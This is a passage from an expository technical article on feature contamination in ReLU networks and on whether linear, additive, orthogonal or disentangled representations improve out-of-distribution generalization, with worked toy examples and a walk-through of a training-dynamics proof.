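# Feature contamination in neural networks, and whether linear, disentangled features improve out-of-distribution generalization

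## Features, representations and distribution shift

Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay accurate on data that differ systematically from its training data. Neural networks often lack this ability. A network trained to identify animals in photographs from some places may do much worse on photographs of the same species taken elsewhere. Most explanations attribute this to a coincidence in the training data. For example, if one species appeared mostly on grass, the network may have learned to identify it by the grass. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed instead that networks learn background features even when those features are uncorrelated with the species in the training data.

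A camera trap is a heat- or motion-triggered camera fixed in one spot, so its background barely changes from picture to picture while the animals come and go. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) uses such pictures to test generalization. Its dataset covers 20 camera locations in the American Southwest and 15 classes of animal, such as bobcat, coyote and "bird". The region was kept small so that the species would stay the same from one camera to the next. The pictures from different cameras therefore differ mostly in scenery and light.

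### Neurons, layers and training

A network receives a picture as a list of pixel values. A neuron multiplies each value by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total, called the pre-activation, through a fixed nonlinear activation function. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write the output as $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $x$ is the input, $w$ the weights, $b$ the bias and $\sigma$ the activation function. A very common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max\{z, 0\}$, which leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Networks need a nonlinear activation function because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer.

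Suppose, as a simplification, that a neuron has only two inputs, one measuring how coyote-like an animal's ears are and the other how bright the ground is. Both range from 0 to 1 in the training pictures. The neuron has weights of 2 and 0.5 and a bias of −1. For a coyote (ears 1) on mid-toned ground (brightness 0.4), the pre-activation is 2 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. For a bobcat (ears 0) on the same ground, it is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the output is zero. The output is zero for bobcats at every brightness in the training range, so the weight on brightness does no visible harm in training. But on fresh snow with a brightness of 3, the bobcat's pre-activation is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the neuron responds as it would to an animal with somewhat coyote-like ears.

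A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs. For a given picture, their outputs form a vector, which is the picture's representation at that layer and the input to the next. The last layer usually has no activation function, so it is a linear readout that turns the final representation into one score per species.

A feature is a property of the input that varies from picture to picture, such as ear shape, the color of the ground, or the time of day. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of inputs or of representations, so that moving further in that direction means more of the property. Zhang and colleagues sort features by their relation to the label. Core features, which would include ear shape, predict the label in every distribution under consideration. All other features are background features. In camera-trap pictures, many of these describe the scene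 behind the animal, but a smear on the lens is also a background feature.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training set, where the loss measures how far the network's answer for a picture is from the correct label. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of pictures at each step, which takes much less computation than using the whole set.

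The form of that step matters later. For a neuron in the first layer, Petersen and Zech derive the gradient for the weight on input $j$ as $\alpha x_j$, where $\alpha$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's pre-activation. Since $\alpha$ is the same for all of the neuron's weights, a step on one picture is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\alpha\,x,$$

with $\eta$ the step size. The step adds a multiple of the entire picture to the weights, ground and all. There is one exception. ReLU is flat for negative pre-activations, so $\alpha$ is zero there, and a picture that leaves the neuron at zero does not change its weights. With the toy neuron above, a coyote picture can move the weight on brightness and a bobcat picture cannot.

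### Linear probes

A linear probe is the standard tool for finding out what can be read from a representation. The researcher freezes the network, collects its representations $h$ of many pictures at one layer, and trains a linear classifier on them, $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$. Softmax converts scores into probabilities, and only $W$ and $b$ change during training. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers, because they take a reading without altering what they measure. The labels can differ from those of the network's own task. With camera-trap pictures, one could train a probe for the species, another for the color of the ground, and a third for the camera that took the picture.

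The probe is kept linear so that it tests whether the network has made information easy to use, not just whether the information is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate this distinction with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information as the photograph, but a person could not quickly find the lion in them. Similarly, a sufficiently powerful classifier might extract the species from raw pixels, but a linear one succeeds only if the network's features already make the species close to linearly separable.

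If a probe can recover the ground color from a representation, the color is linearly decodable there, but the network's own readout may not use it. Zhang and colleagues train their probes on representations of familiar data and test them on both familiar and unfamiliar data. A poor score on the unfamiliar data can therefore come from a poor representation, or from a probe that learned to rely on the wrong part of a good one.

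### In and out of distribution

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution (ID) when the joint probabilities match those of training, $P^{tr}(X,Y) = P^{te}(X,Y)$, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) when they do not. Here $X$ is the picture and $Y$ is the species. Beery and colleagues created both kinds of test from one collection of pictures. They trained on pictures taken at ten locations on even-numbered days and used those from odd-numbered days at the same locations as the ID test. The OOD test used nine other locations, and the one remaining location was used to choose between models. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have introduced seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife. The iWildCam animal recognition competitions also split their data by camera, to avoid overfitting to one set of backgrounds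 (*The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset*, 2021).

A new camera location is roughly a case of what Tamang and colleagues call covariate shift, where $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y|X)$ stays the same. The background is different, but a coyote is still labeled a coyote. They contrast covariate shift with semantic shift, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given an image of a fox. Neither feature contamination nor the argument about linear features has much to do with semantic shift.

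How well should a model do out of distribution? Zhang and colleagues follow a common convention and score a model by its worst case. Given a set $\mathbb{D}$ of distributions that the model ought to handle, its OOD risk is the largest expected loss on any of them,

$$R_{OOD}(h) = \max_{D \in \mathbb{D}} R_D(h),$$

where $h$ here stands for the model. The set cannot contain everything, since no model does well on every conceivable distribution. In their setting the core features keep their relation to the label throughout $\mathbb{D}$, so a model that used only those would be safe.

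### Three kinds of shift

Calling data OOD does not specify what changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn by trial and error, and it applies equally to image classifiers. At least three things can change between one set of camera traps and another, and an argument about one of them may not hold for the others.

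A feature can take values at test that it never took in training, as when all the training cameras stood in dry scrub and the new one stands in snow. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, call this unseen data shift. Formally, some value $v$ of an attribute has probability zero in training and more than zero at test. Their definition also requires training to include several other values of the attribute, so that a model has a chance to learn that the attribute is irrelevant. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, call it interpolation when the missing value falls between familiar values, and extrapolation when it falls beyond them, as with large objects after training on small and medium ones. Extrapolation is difficult in principle because infinitely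 many data-generating processes fit the same training window equally well and then diverge outside it (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026, *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*). Good ID accuracy therefore cannot show which of these processes a network has captured.

Familiar values can also appear in new combinations. For example, the training images may show coyotes only at the desert cameras and bobcats only at the woodland ones, while a test image shows a bobcat in the desert. Compositional generalization means handling such combinations correctly. It matters because the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifteen animal classes and 20 locations make 300 pairs, and adding four kinds of lighting would make 1,200 combinations. In general, $k$ concepts with $n$ values each give $n^k$ combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal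 Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, treat a training set as a small subset of these combinations. Their example is a cat on a person, which is common in photographs, and a person on a cat, which is not.

Finally, a correlation between a feature and the label in the training data can fail to hold at test time. Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark, consists of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, according to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). About 95 percent of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. All four combinations of bird and background occur in training, and only their proportions change at test time.

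Real shifts mix these types. In an example from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A blue square is therefore a new combination and also breaks the correlation between shape and color. Roder and Schweighofer deliberately create the same overlap in one version of Waterbirds by removing the 240 mismatched birds from training. This overlap is one reason researchers often discuss OOD failure as if it were all about correlations, even though a feature can move outside its training range without ever having been part of a correlation.

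### The usual explanation, and two questions it leaves

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other, but it can still be useful for prediction. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the moon. Altering the tide would not brighten the sky, but the pattern is stable enough to use for prediction. Machine learning models run into trouble when they rely on correlations that are not stable. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace these to the way people collect data, which can leave too few examples to rule out the wrong pattern, over-represent some groups, or introduce sampling noise.

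In the standard explanation, a network comes to depend on such a correlation because the training loss only compares its outputs with the labels, regardless of whether those outputs are based on the animal or the ground. If most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, and grass is easier to learn than the shape of a cow, SGD can lower the loss quickly by using the grass. The network may then misclassify a cow on sand. Zhang and colleagues call this the prevailing narrative about OOD failure, and it has shaped the remedies. Some methods give more weight to rare groups in training, others look for features whose relation to the label holds across several environments, and Roder and Schweighofer cut animals out and paste them onto randomly chosen backgrounds. All of these try to remove the advantage a network gains from using the background.

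Suppose every species appears equally often in front of every background, and there are enough pictures that chance correlations are negligible. The background then doesn't predict the label, so the usual explanation doesn't obviously explain why a network would still fail at a new camera, or why the toy neuron has a weight of 0.5 on brightness. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is feature contamination, in which background features that are independent of the label build up during training in the weights of the same neurons that learn core features.

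The other question is whether more orderly features would prevent the failure. In *Disentangled Representation Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) expect disentanglement to improve generalization. In a disentangled representation, each factor of variation has its own coordinates, so a readout for species could use the species coordinates without those for the ground. Uselis and colleagues argue for a related structure, linear factorization, in which the representation of a combination of concept values is the sum of one vector for each value.

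Linear or disentangled features could plausibly help, but they might not. A readout is insensitive to the ground only if its weights on the ground coordinates are close to zero, and giving animal and ground separate coordinates does not ensure this. An encoder that separates animal from ground in dry scrub may also fail to do so in snow. The two lines of work also study different kinds of shift. Uselis and colleagues study new combinations of familiar values, while Zhang and colleagues analyze a failure that arises when a background feature takes unfamiliar values. Evidence that linear features help with new combinations may be only weak evidence that they help with unfamiliar backgrounds such as snow.

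## Linearly readable, additive, orthogonal and disentangled representations

Researchers use the words "linear" and "disentangled" for at least four different properties of a representation. They may mean that a linear probe can read each concept from the representation, or that the representation is a sum of vectors, one for the value of each concept. They may also mean that changes in different concepts move the representation in orthogonal directions, or that each concept has its own coordinates. A representation can have some of these properties without the others.

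A small example is enough to tell them apart. Suppose every picture shows one item with a shape, $s = 1$ for a square and $s = -1$ for a circle, and a color, $c = 1$ for red and $c = -1$ for blue. At some layer, the network's representation is

$$h = (s,\; c,\; b\,s\,c),$$

where $b$ is a fixed number, zero or larger. A red square is $(1, 1, b)$ and a blue square is $(1, -1, -b)$. The third coordinate depends on the combination, not on shape or color alone. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study networks with the same two concepts and treat this kind of interaction as noise.

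### Linear decodability

Uselis and colleagues define linear decodability for all concepts at once. It requires a matrix $W$ and a vector $a$ such that, for every combination of concept values, $Wh + a$ gives each concept's correct value a higher score than that concept's other values.

Real probes make some errors, so a practical definition needs a tolerance. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, fix a model, a layer, a feature $y$ and a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and require some $W$ and $a$ with

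$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(W h(x) + a,\; y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is one minus the probe's accuracy, which is why researchers usually measure decodability by accuracy on held-out data. The definition depends on $\mathcal{D}$, so a concept can be decodable over one distribution but not another.

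In the example, shape is decodable from the first coordinate and color from the second, whatever the value of $b$. If $b = 0$, the four items are the corners of a flat square, with the red square and the blue circle at opposite corners, so no straight line separates those two from the other two. If $b > 0$, the third coordinate separates them.

Such products also occur in real networks. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99 percent in a middle layer. A piece's color is the product of whose piece it is and whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot compute that product from the two separate facts, so a poor probe score may only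 mean that the researcher picked the wrong feature.

### Linear factorization

In symbols, a representation has linear factorization, or is additive, if for every combination of concept values

$$h(v_1, \dots, v_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i, v_i}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of concept $i$, and $u_{i, v_i}$ is the vector for that value. This is a strong condition because, with the 15 animal classes and 20 camera locations, 35 vectors would have to produce all 300 representations.

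With two binary concepts, additivity means that the four representations form a parallelogram, so changing a circle to a square adds the same vector whether the shape is red or blue. The best-known example is in word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". It is less clear how far this pattern extends, since Lee and colleagues report that one set of embeddings, GloVe, solved 75 percent of such analogies on earlier tests but under 30 percent on a larger benchmark.

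In the shape-and-color example, going from circle to square adds $(2, 0, 2b)$ for red items and $(2, 0, -2b)$ for blue ones. If $b \neq 0$, these changes differ, so the representation isn't additive even though shape is perfectly decodable. Additivity doesn't guarantee decodability either. The one-number representation $h = s + c$ is additive, but it maps both a red circle and a blue square to 0, so shape can't always be decoded from it.

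To measure additivity, Uselis and colleagues subtract the overall mean and estimate each $u_{i,j}$ as the average of all representations that share that value. They then ask how much of the variance the sums explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \big\| h(x) - \sum_i u_{i, v_i(x)} \big\|^2}{\sum_x \big\| h(x) - \bar h \big\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean representation, which is zero after centering. In the example, the average for squares is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the average for red items is $(0, 1, 0)$. The third coordinate averages out, which leaves an error of $b^2$ out of a total of $2 + b^2$. So $R^2 = 2/(2 + b^2)$, or 1, 0.89 and 0.67 for $b = 0$, 0.5 and 1.

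Uselis and colleagues refine the score by projecting the representations onto the directions that the probes use, which removes variation unrelated to the concepts, and by rescaling the space so that a few dominant directions cannot inflate the result. However, the projected $R^2$ measures additivity only in the part of the space that those probes use. In the example, probes trained on all four items give the third coordinate no weight, so the projection deletes it and the score is 1 for every $b$.

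### Cross-concept orthogonality

Orthogonality adds a condition on angles. For two different concepts $i$ and $j$, the step between any two values of $i$ must be at right angles to the step between any two values of $j$:

$$(u_{i,p} - u_{i,q}) \cdot (u_{j,r} - u_{j,t}) = 0 .$$

Orthogonality does not apply to steps within a concept, so the directions from red to blue and from red to green may be at any angle. It is measured by the cosine between steps in different concepts, averaged over pairs of concepts. A cosine of 0 means a right angle.

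An additive representation need not be orthogonal. Take $h = (s + c,\; c)$, where $s$ encodes shape and $c$ encodes color. Changing the shape moves $h$ by $(2, 0)$, and changing the color moves it by $(2, 2)$. The cosine between these two vectors is 0.71, but a probe can still recover the shape by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy", whose vectors overlap. The cat probe works perfectly because it is orthogonal to the happy vector, even though the cat vector is not. But training a probe to find such weights generally requires data in which the other concept varies.

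Averaging and high dimension can both make representations look more orthogonal than they are. In the original example, the averaged steps for shape and color are $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$, which are orthogonal for every $b$. But turning a red circle into a red square adds $(2, 0, 2b)$, and turning a blue square into a red one adds $(0, 2, 2b)$. The cosine between those steps is $b^2/(1 + b^2)$, or 0.5 at $b = 1$. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03 in absolute value, and Lee and colleagues cite work by Golechha and Nandi showing that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal. A cosine near zero therefore means little without an $R^2$ and a random baseline.

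### Disentanglement

Wang and colleagues give two definitions of disentanglement. Under the intuitive one, from Bengio and colleagues, each variable in the representation responds to one factor of variation and stays roughly constant when the others change. Under the more formal one, from Higgins and colleagues, the representation splits into parts, and transforming one factor, for example by recoloring the item, changes only that factor's part. Those parts can be any subspaces, at any angle to the coordinate axes. The common metrics are stricter because they test whether each factor has its own coordinate or block of coordinates.

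A representation that is disentangled in the strict sense is also additive and orthogonal, because each factor contributes a vector that is zero outside its own block of coordinates. A linear probe may still recover a factor imperfectly, for example if a coordinate holds the cube of an object's size instead of the size itself.

The reverse does not hold. Set $b = 0$, drop the empty third coordinate and rotate the rest by 45 degrees:

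$$h = \left(\tfrac{s - c}{\sqrt 2},\; \tfrac{s + c}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

Changing the shape now moves the representation by $(\sqrt 2, \sqrt 2)$ for both colors, and changing the color moves it by $(-\sqrt 2, \sqrt 2)$. The representation is still additive and orthogonal, and a probe recovers both concepts perfectly. But it is no longer disentangled, because each coordinate depends equally on shape and color.

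A standard metric is DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the calculation. First, train a probe to predict each of the $K$ factors from the representation. Record in $R_{ij}$ how important coordinate $i$ is for predicting factor $j$, scaled so that the importances for each factor sum to 1. Then turn each coordinate's row into proportions, $P_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{ik}$, and compute

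$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ik} \log_K P_{ik} .$$

The score $D_i$ is 1 if coordinate $i$ matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score $D$ is an average of the $D_i$ weighted by each coordinate's total importance. Completeness, $C$, applies the same calculation to each factor across the coordinates, and is high when only one coordinate matters for each factor. Informativeness, $I$, is one minus the prediction error.

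If we use absolute probe weights as the importances, the unrotated code $(s, c)$ scores $D = C = I = 1$. After the 45-degree rotation, every importance is one half, so $D$ and $C$ fall to 0 while $I$ stays at 1. A rotation of only 10 degrees lowers $D$ to 0.39. Features can therefore be perfectly additive and orthogonal and still have a low $D$.

A high $D$ can also be misleading. For $h = (s, c, sc)$, linear probes trained on all four items give the third coordinate zero weight, so its importance is zero and DCI gives a perfect score to a representation that is not additive. $D$ also depends heavily on the choice of probe. On photographs of a robot arm, Eastwood and colleagues obtained a $D$ of 0.84 for the raw pixels with a random forest and 0.22 with a small neural network. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses gradient-boosted trees, so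 DCI scores from different papers may not be comparable. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes the entropy formula itself and gives an example of a code that is disentangled by the paper's definition but scores only 0.6.

Eastwood and colleagues also checked which scores correlate with a representation's usefulness, measured by the performance of new linear probes. Across 30 learned representations, the correlation was 0.96 for explicitness, which measures how simple a probe can be and still extract the factors. It was much weaker for $D$ and $C$.

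### The abstraction score and probe transfer

None of these metrics directly measures whether a probe trained in one context works in another. For that, Yang and colleagues use the abstraction score, which neuroscientists call parallelism. Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the mean representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and $u_{\text{blue}}$ the same difference for blue items. The score is the cosine between them,

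$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\|\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|} .$$

In the example, $u_{\text{red}} = (2, 0, 2b)$ and $u_{\text{blue}} = (2, 0, -2b)$, so $\alpha = (1 - b^2)/(1 + b^2)$. This equals 1 when $b = 0$, 0.6 when $b = 0.5$, and 0 when $b = 1$.

Now train a shape probe on red items only. Among red items the third coordinate is $b\,s$, another copy of the shape, and a probe that uses both copies separates squares from circles better than one that uses only the first. Among blue items the third coordinate is $-b\,s$, so the same weight counts against the right answer. Yang and colleagues derive the resulting error on blue items as

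$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u_{\text{blue}}\|\,\alpha}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the blue items along the probe direction, within each shape. The reasoning is short. Measured from the midpoint between the two blue means, squares lie at $u_{\text{blue}}/2$ and circles at $-u_{\text{blue}}/2$. Along the red probe's direction those become $\pm\|u_{\text{blue}}\|\alpha/2$. An error occurs when noise carries an item across zero.

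Suppose individual pictures scatter around the four points with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The table gives the red-trained probe's error on both colors and the unprojected $R^2$ of the four points.

| $b$ | $\alpha$ | $R^2$ | Error on red | Error on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.2% | 50% |

The probe gets better on red items as it gets worse on blue ones, so good accuracy on familiar data does not show that a probe will transfer. At $b = 2$, the abstraction score is −0.6 and the probe misclassifies more than 99 percent of blue items. A probe trained on both colors uses only the first coordinate and has an error of 2.3 percent for every $b$, so the information needed to classify both colors is always present.

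The formula assumes that the probe's direction is the difference between the two red means, which a probe trained by gradient descent may not match. It also assumes that the scores of the blue items are roughly Gaussian, with the same spread for squares and circles. Yang and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the measured error in a deep ReLU network trained on synthetic data.

The formula assumes that someone re-centers the blue items on their own midpoint before applying the probe, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. The earlier example, $h = (s + c,\; c)$, is additive with $\alpha = 1$, so the formula predicts an error of 2.3 percent. Red squares and circles have first coordinates of 2 and 0, so a probe trained on them puts its threshold at 1. Blue squares and circles have first coordinates of 0 and −2, both below that threshold. Without re-centering,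 the probe therefore calls nearly all blue items circles and is wrong about half the time. The shape direction is the same in both colors, but changing the color shifts every item along it. This can happen even when the abstraction score is high, but not when the shape and color directions are orthogonal.

A high $\alpha$ also doesn't guarantee a wide margin. In $h = (s + \tfrac{1}{2}sc,\; c)$, the two shapes are 3 apart when red and 1 apart when blue, and the direction between them is the same for both colors. Here $\alpha$ is 1 and $R^2$ is 0.89, the same $R^2$ as for $b = 0.5$ in the table, but the error on blue items is 16 percent rather than 9 percent.

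### What the linear representation hypothesis asserts

The linear representation hypothesis, in the form that Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022, is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all features a network uses, from a weak version, which covers some. The strong version appears to be false. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, for example, and Csordás and colleagues found recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample could be one of the features it doesn't cover.

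It is also unclear which property "directions" refers to. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims, and its members line up with the properties above as follows:

- The decoding version holds that a linear probe can read the feature, which is linear decodability and nothing more.
- The displacement version holds that changing a concept moves the representation in a constant direction. Park and colleagues' formal definition requires all such changes to be positive multiples of one vector, which Yang and colleagues show is the same as $\alpha = 1$. Full additivity also requires the changes to have equal lengths.
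- The superposition version writes the representation as a sum of feature vectors with varying coefficients. It asserts linear factorization if each coefficient depends on only one concept. It cannot require orthogonality if there are more features than dimensions, as a space has no more mutually orthogonal directions than it has dimensions.

Park and colleagues also claim that concepts that can vary independently are represented orthogonally. They measure angles with an inner product chosen to make such concepts orthogonal, rather than the usual one. Uselis and colleagues argue that a model needs both additivity and orthogonality to generalize reliably to new combinations of concepts. None of these versions requires disentanglement, in the sense of a separate coordinate for each concept.

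Yao and colleagues suggest assessing evidence on these claims by checking which properties stay the same under a change of coordinates. Any invertible linear map preserves decodability and additivity. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosines, but unequal stretching does not. Doubling the third coordinate in the example turns $b = 0.5$ into $b = 1$ and lowers $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0, although the representation contains the same information. A cosine is therefore evidence about a representation under a particular choice of scale, and a readout trained on stretched features may transfer differently. Even rotation can change the DCI score.

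Lee and colleagues add that probes can test only whether a representation has formed. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the representation and observe the output. Lee and colleagues also note that the main theorems cover only a language model's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

Even when a concept has its own direction, researchers have to estimate that direction from examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that factors that co-occur with the concept in those examples can contaminate the estimate. The red-trained probe, for example, put weight on the third coordinate as well as the first, although the first alone would have been enough.

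## How irrelevant features enter a neuron's weights

A ReLU neuron's weights change only when its pre-activation is above zero, so a neuron that already responds to coyotes gets almost no updates from bobcats. Zhang and colleagues prove that this asymmetry is enough to cause feature contamination in a two-layer network. The proof applies to synthetic data with a particular structure and depends heavily on some details of that structure.

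### The data model

Each input is a vector of $d$ numbers that combines $d_0$ features. Feature $j$ is a fixed direction $m_j$ of length 1, at right angles to every other feature. A training example starts with a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Every feature then gets a random strength $z_j$ between 0 and 1, independent of the label and of the other strengths. The input is

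$$x = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y\, z_j\, m_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j\, m_j .$$

The label affects only the sign of the core features. If $+1$ stands for coyotes and $-1$ for bobcats, the ear-shape feature is positive for coyotes and negative for bobcats, while the ground-brightness feature is positive for both.

In the test data, the core features behave as before, but every background feature changes sign. The background strengths come from distributions between −1 and 0, with means clearly below zero.

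The background strengths carry no information about the label, so there is no spurious correlation to exploit. Core and background features lie in orthogonal directions, so they aren't entangled in the input either. A linear classifier that sums the core coordinates of $x$ and takes the sign is correct on every training and test example. If a trained network fails on the test data, training must have led it to a different solution.

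The theorems are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as $d_0$ becomes very large. They require the input dimension $d$ to grow slightly faster than $d_0^2$ and the core features to outnumber the background features by a factor of about $\log d_0$.

### The network and its training

The network has $m$ ReLU neurons, no bias terms, and a single output:

$$h(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\, \text{ReLU}(\langle w_k, x\rangle).$$

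The angle brackets denote the dot product. The hidden weights $w_k$ start at small random values. Each output weight $a_k$ is randomly set to $+1/m$ or $-1/m$ and never changes, so a neuron can only raise the output (a positive neuron) or only lower it (a negative neuron).

Training uses the hinge loss, $\max\{1 - y\,h(x),\, 0\}$, which is zero once the output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. SGD draws a large batch of new examples at every step, so the network has no repeated examples to memorize. Zhang and colleagues also include weight decay, which shrinks all the hidden weights slightly at each step.

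### Two pictures and one neuron

The mechanism appears even with one core feature, one background feature and all strengths equal to 0.5. If we write the core coordinate first, a coyote is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and a bobcat is $(-0.5, 0.5)$.

Early in training, the network's outputs are still close to zero and every example has a positive loss. When a coyote activates a positive neuron, the update adds a small multiple of $(0.5, 0.5)$ to the neuron's weights. When a bobcat activates it, the update subtracts the same multiple of $(-0.5, 0.5)$ because the bobcat has the opposite label. This is equivalent to adding that multiple of $(0.5, -0.5)$. Together, the two updates add the same multiple of $(1, 0)$, so the core weight grows and the background weight returns to its starting value.

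If the neuron stops firing for bobcats, only the coyote's update remains, and it adds $(0.5, 0.5)$. The background weight then grows as fast as the core weight, even though the ground is equally bright behind both animals. Previously, the bobcat updates removed the background weight that the coyote updates added.

A linear neuron has no threshold below which updates stop. It gets both updates on every step, and the background cancels.

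### The gradient on a background feature

For the general case, Zhang and colleagues project the gradient onto a background feature. Ignoring weight decay, the weight of neuron $k$ along $m_j$ changes at each step in proportion to

$$a_k\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, y \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y\,h(x) < 1\} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\langle w_k, x\rangle \ge 0\} \cdot z_j \,\big].$$

Each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first is 1 for examples that still have a positive loss, which early in training means all of them. The second is 1 for examples that activate the neuron.

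Take a positive neuron and leave out the constant $1/m$. Since half of the examples have each label, the expectation splits into

$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{fires}\}\, z_j \mid y = 1\big] - \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{fires}\}\, z_j \mid y = -1\big] \;\approx\; \tfrac12\, \mu_j\, (p_+ - p_-).$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the mean of $z_j$, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the neuron's firing rates on the two classes. With $\mu_j = 0.5$, $p_+ = 0.95$ and $p_- = 0.05$, the expression equals $\tfrac12(0.475 - 0.025) = 0.225$. It is zero when the firing rates are equal.

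The approximation treats $z_j$ as independent of whether the neuron fires. The two are slightly dependent, because a neuron with a positive weight on brightness fires a little more often on bright ground. But with hundreds of features of similar weight, any one of them barely changes the pre-activation. For a linear neuron, no approximation is necessary here, because the formula has no firing condition and reduces to $\mathbb{E}[y\,z_j]$, which is exactly zero.

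For a core feature, the input contains $y\,z_j$ instead of $z_j$. The two factors of $y$ multiply to 1, so the contributions from the two classes add up instead of canceling, and the same calculation gives $\tfrac12 \mu_j (p_+ + p_-)$. The table compares how weights on core and irrelevant features grow.

| Neuron | Firing rate, own class | Firing rate, other class | Growth of a core weight | Growth of a background weight |
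|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ReLU | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| ReLU | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Linear | always on | always on | 0.50 | 0 |

A ReLU neuron thus learns the core features at the same rate throughout these stages, but it learns the background features faster as it specializes in one class. At 0.95 and 0.05, each background weight grows 90 percent as fast as each core weight.

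Negative neurons specialize in bobcats, and their core weights grow in the negative direction. But their background weights grow in the positive direction, as those of positive neurons do, because $a_k$ and the label of the examples that make them fire are both negative, so the two signs cancel. A fall in the background strengths at test time therefore lowers the pre-activation of both kinds of neuron.

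### Activation asymmetry and the growth of background weights

The calculation above assumed that the firing rates had already separated. Theorem 4.1 proves that they do. At random initialization, a constant fraction of neurons have a positive average pre-activation on the class that matches their output weight. For such a neuron, each training step raises the average pre-activation on its own class by an amount of order $\eta d_0/m$, where $\eta$ is the step size. On the other class, each step lowers the average by an amount of the same order multiplied by the probability that the neuron still fires there. This decrease slows as the neuron fires less often on that class, but by then its firing rates on the two classes have separated.

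Zhang and colleagues derive firing rates from average pre-activations using the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds how far the distribution of a sum of many independent terms can be from normal. They show that after roughly $m/(\eta\sqrt{d})$ steps, a constant fraction of neurons fire on their own class with probability $1 - O(1/\sqrt{d_0})$ and on the other class with probability tending to zero.

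Theorem 4.2 describes the weights of these neurons after about $m/(\eta d_0)$ steps:

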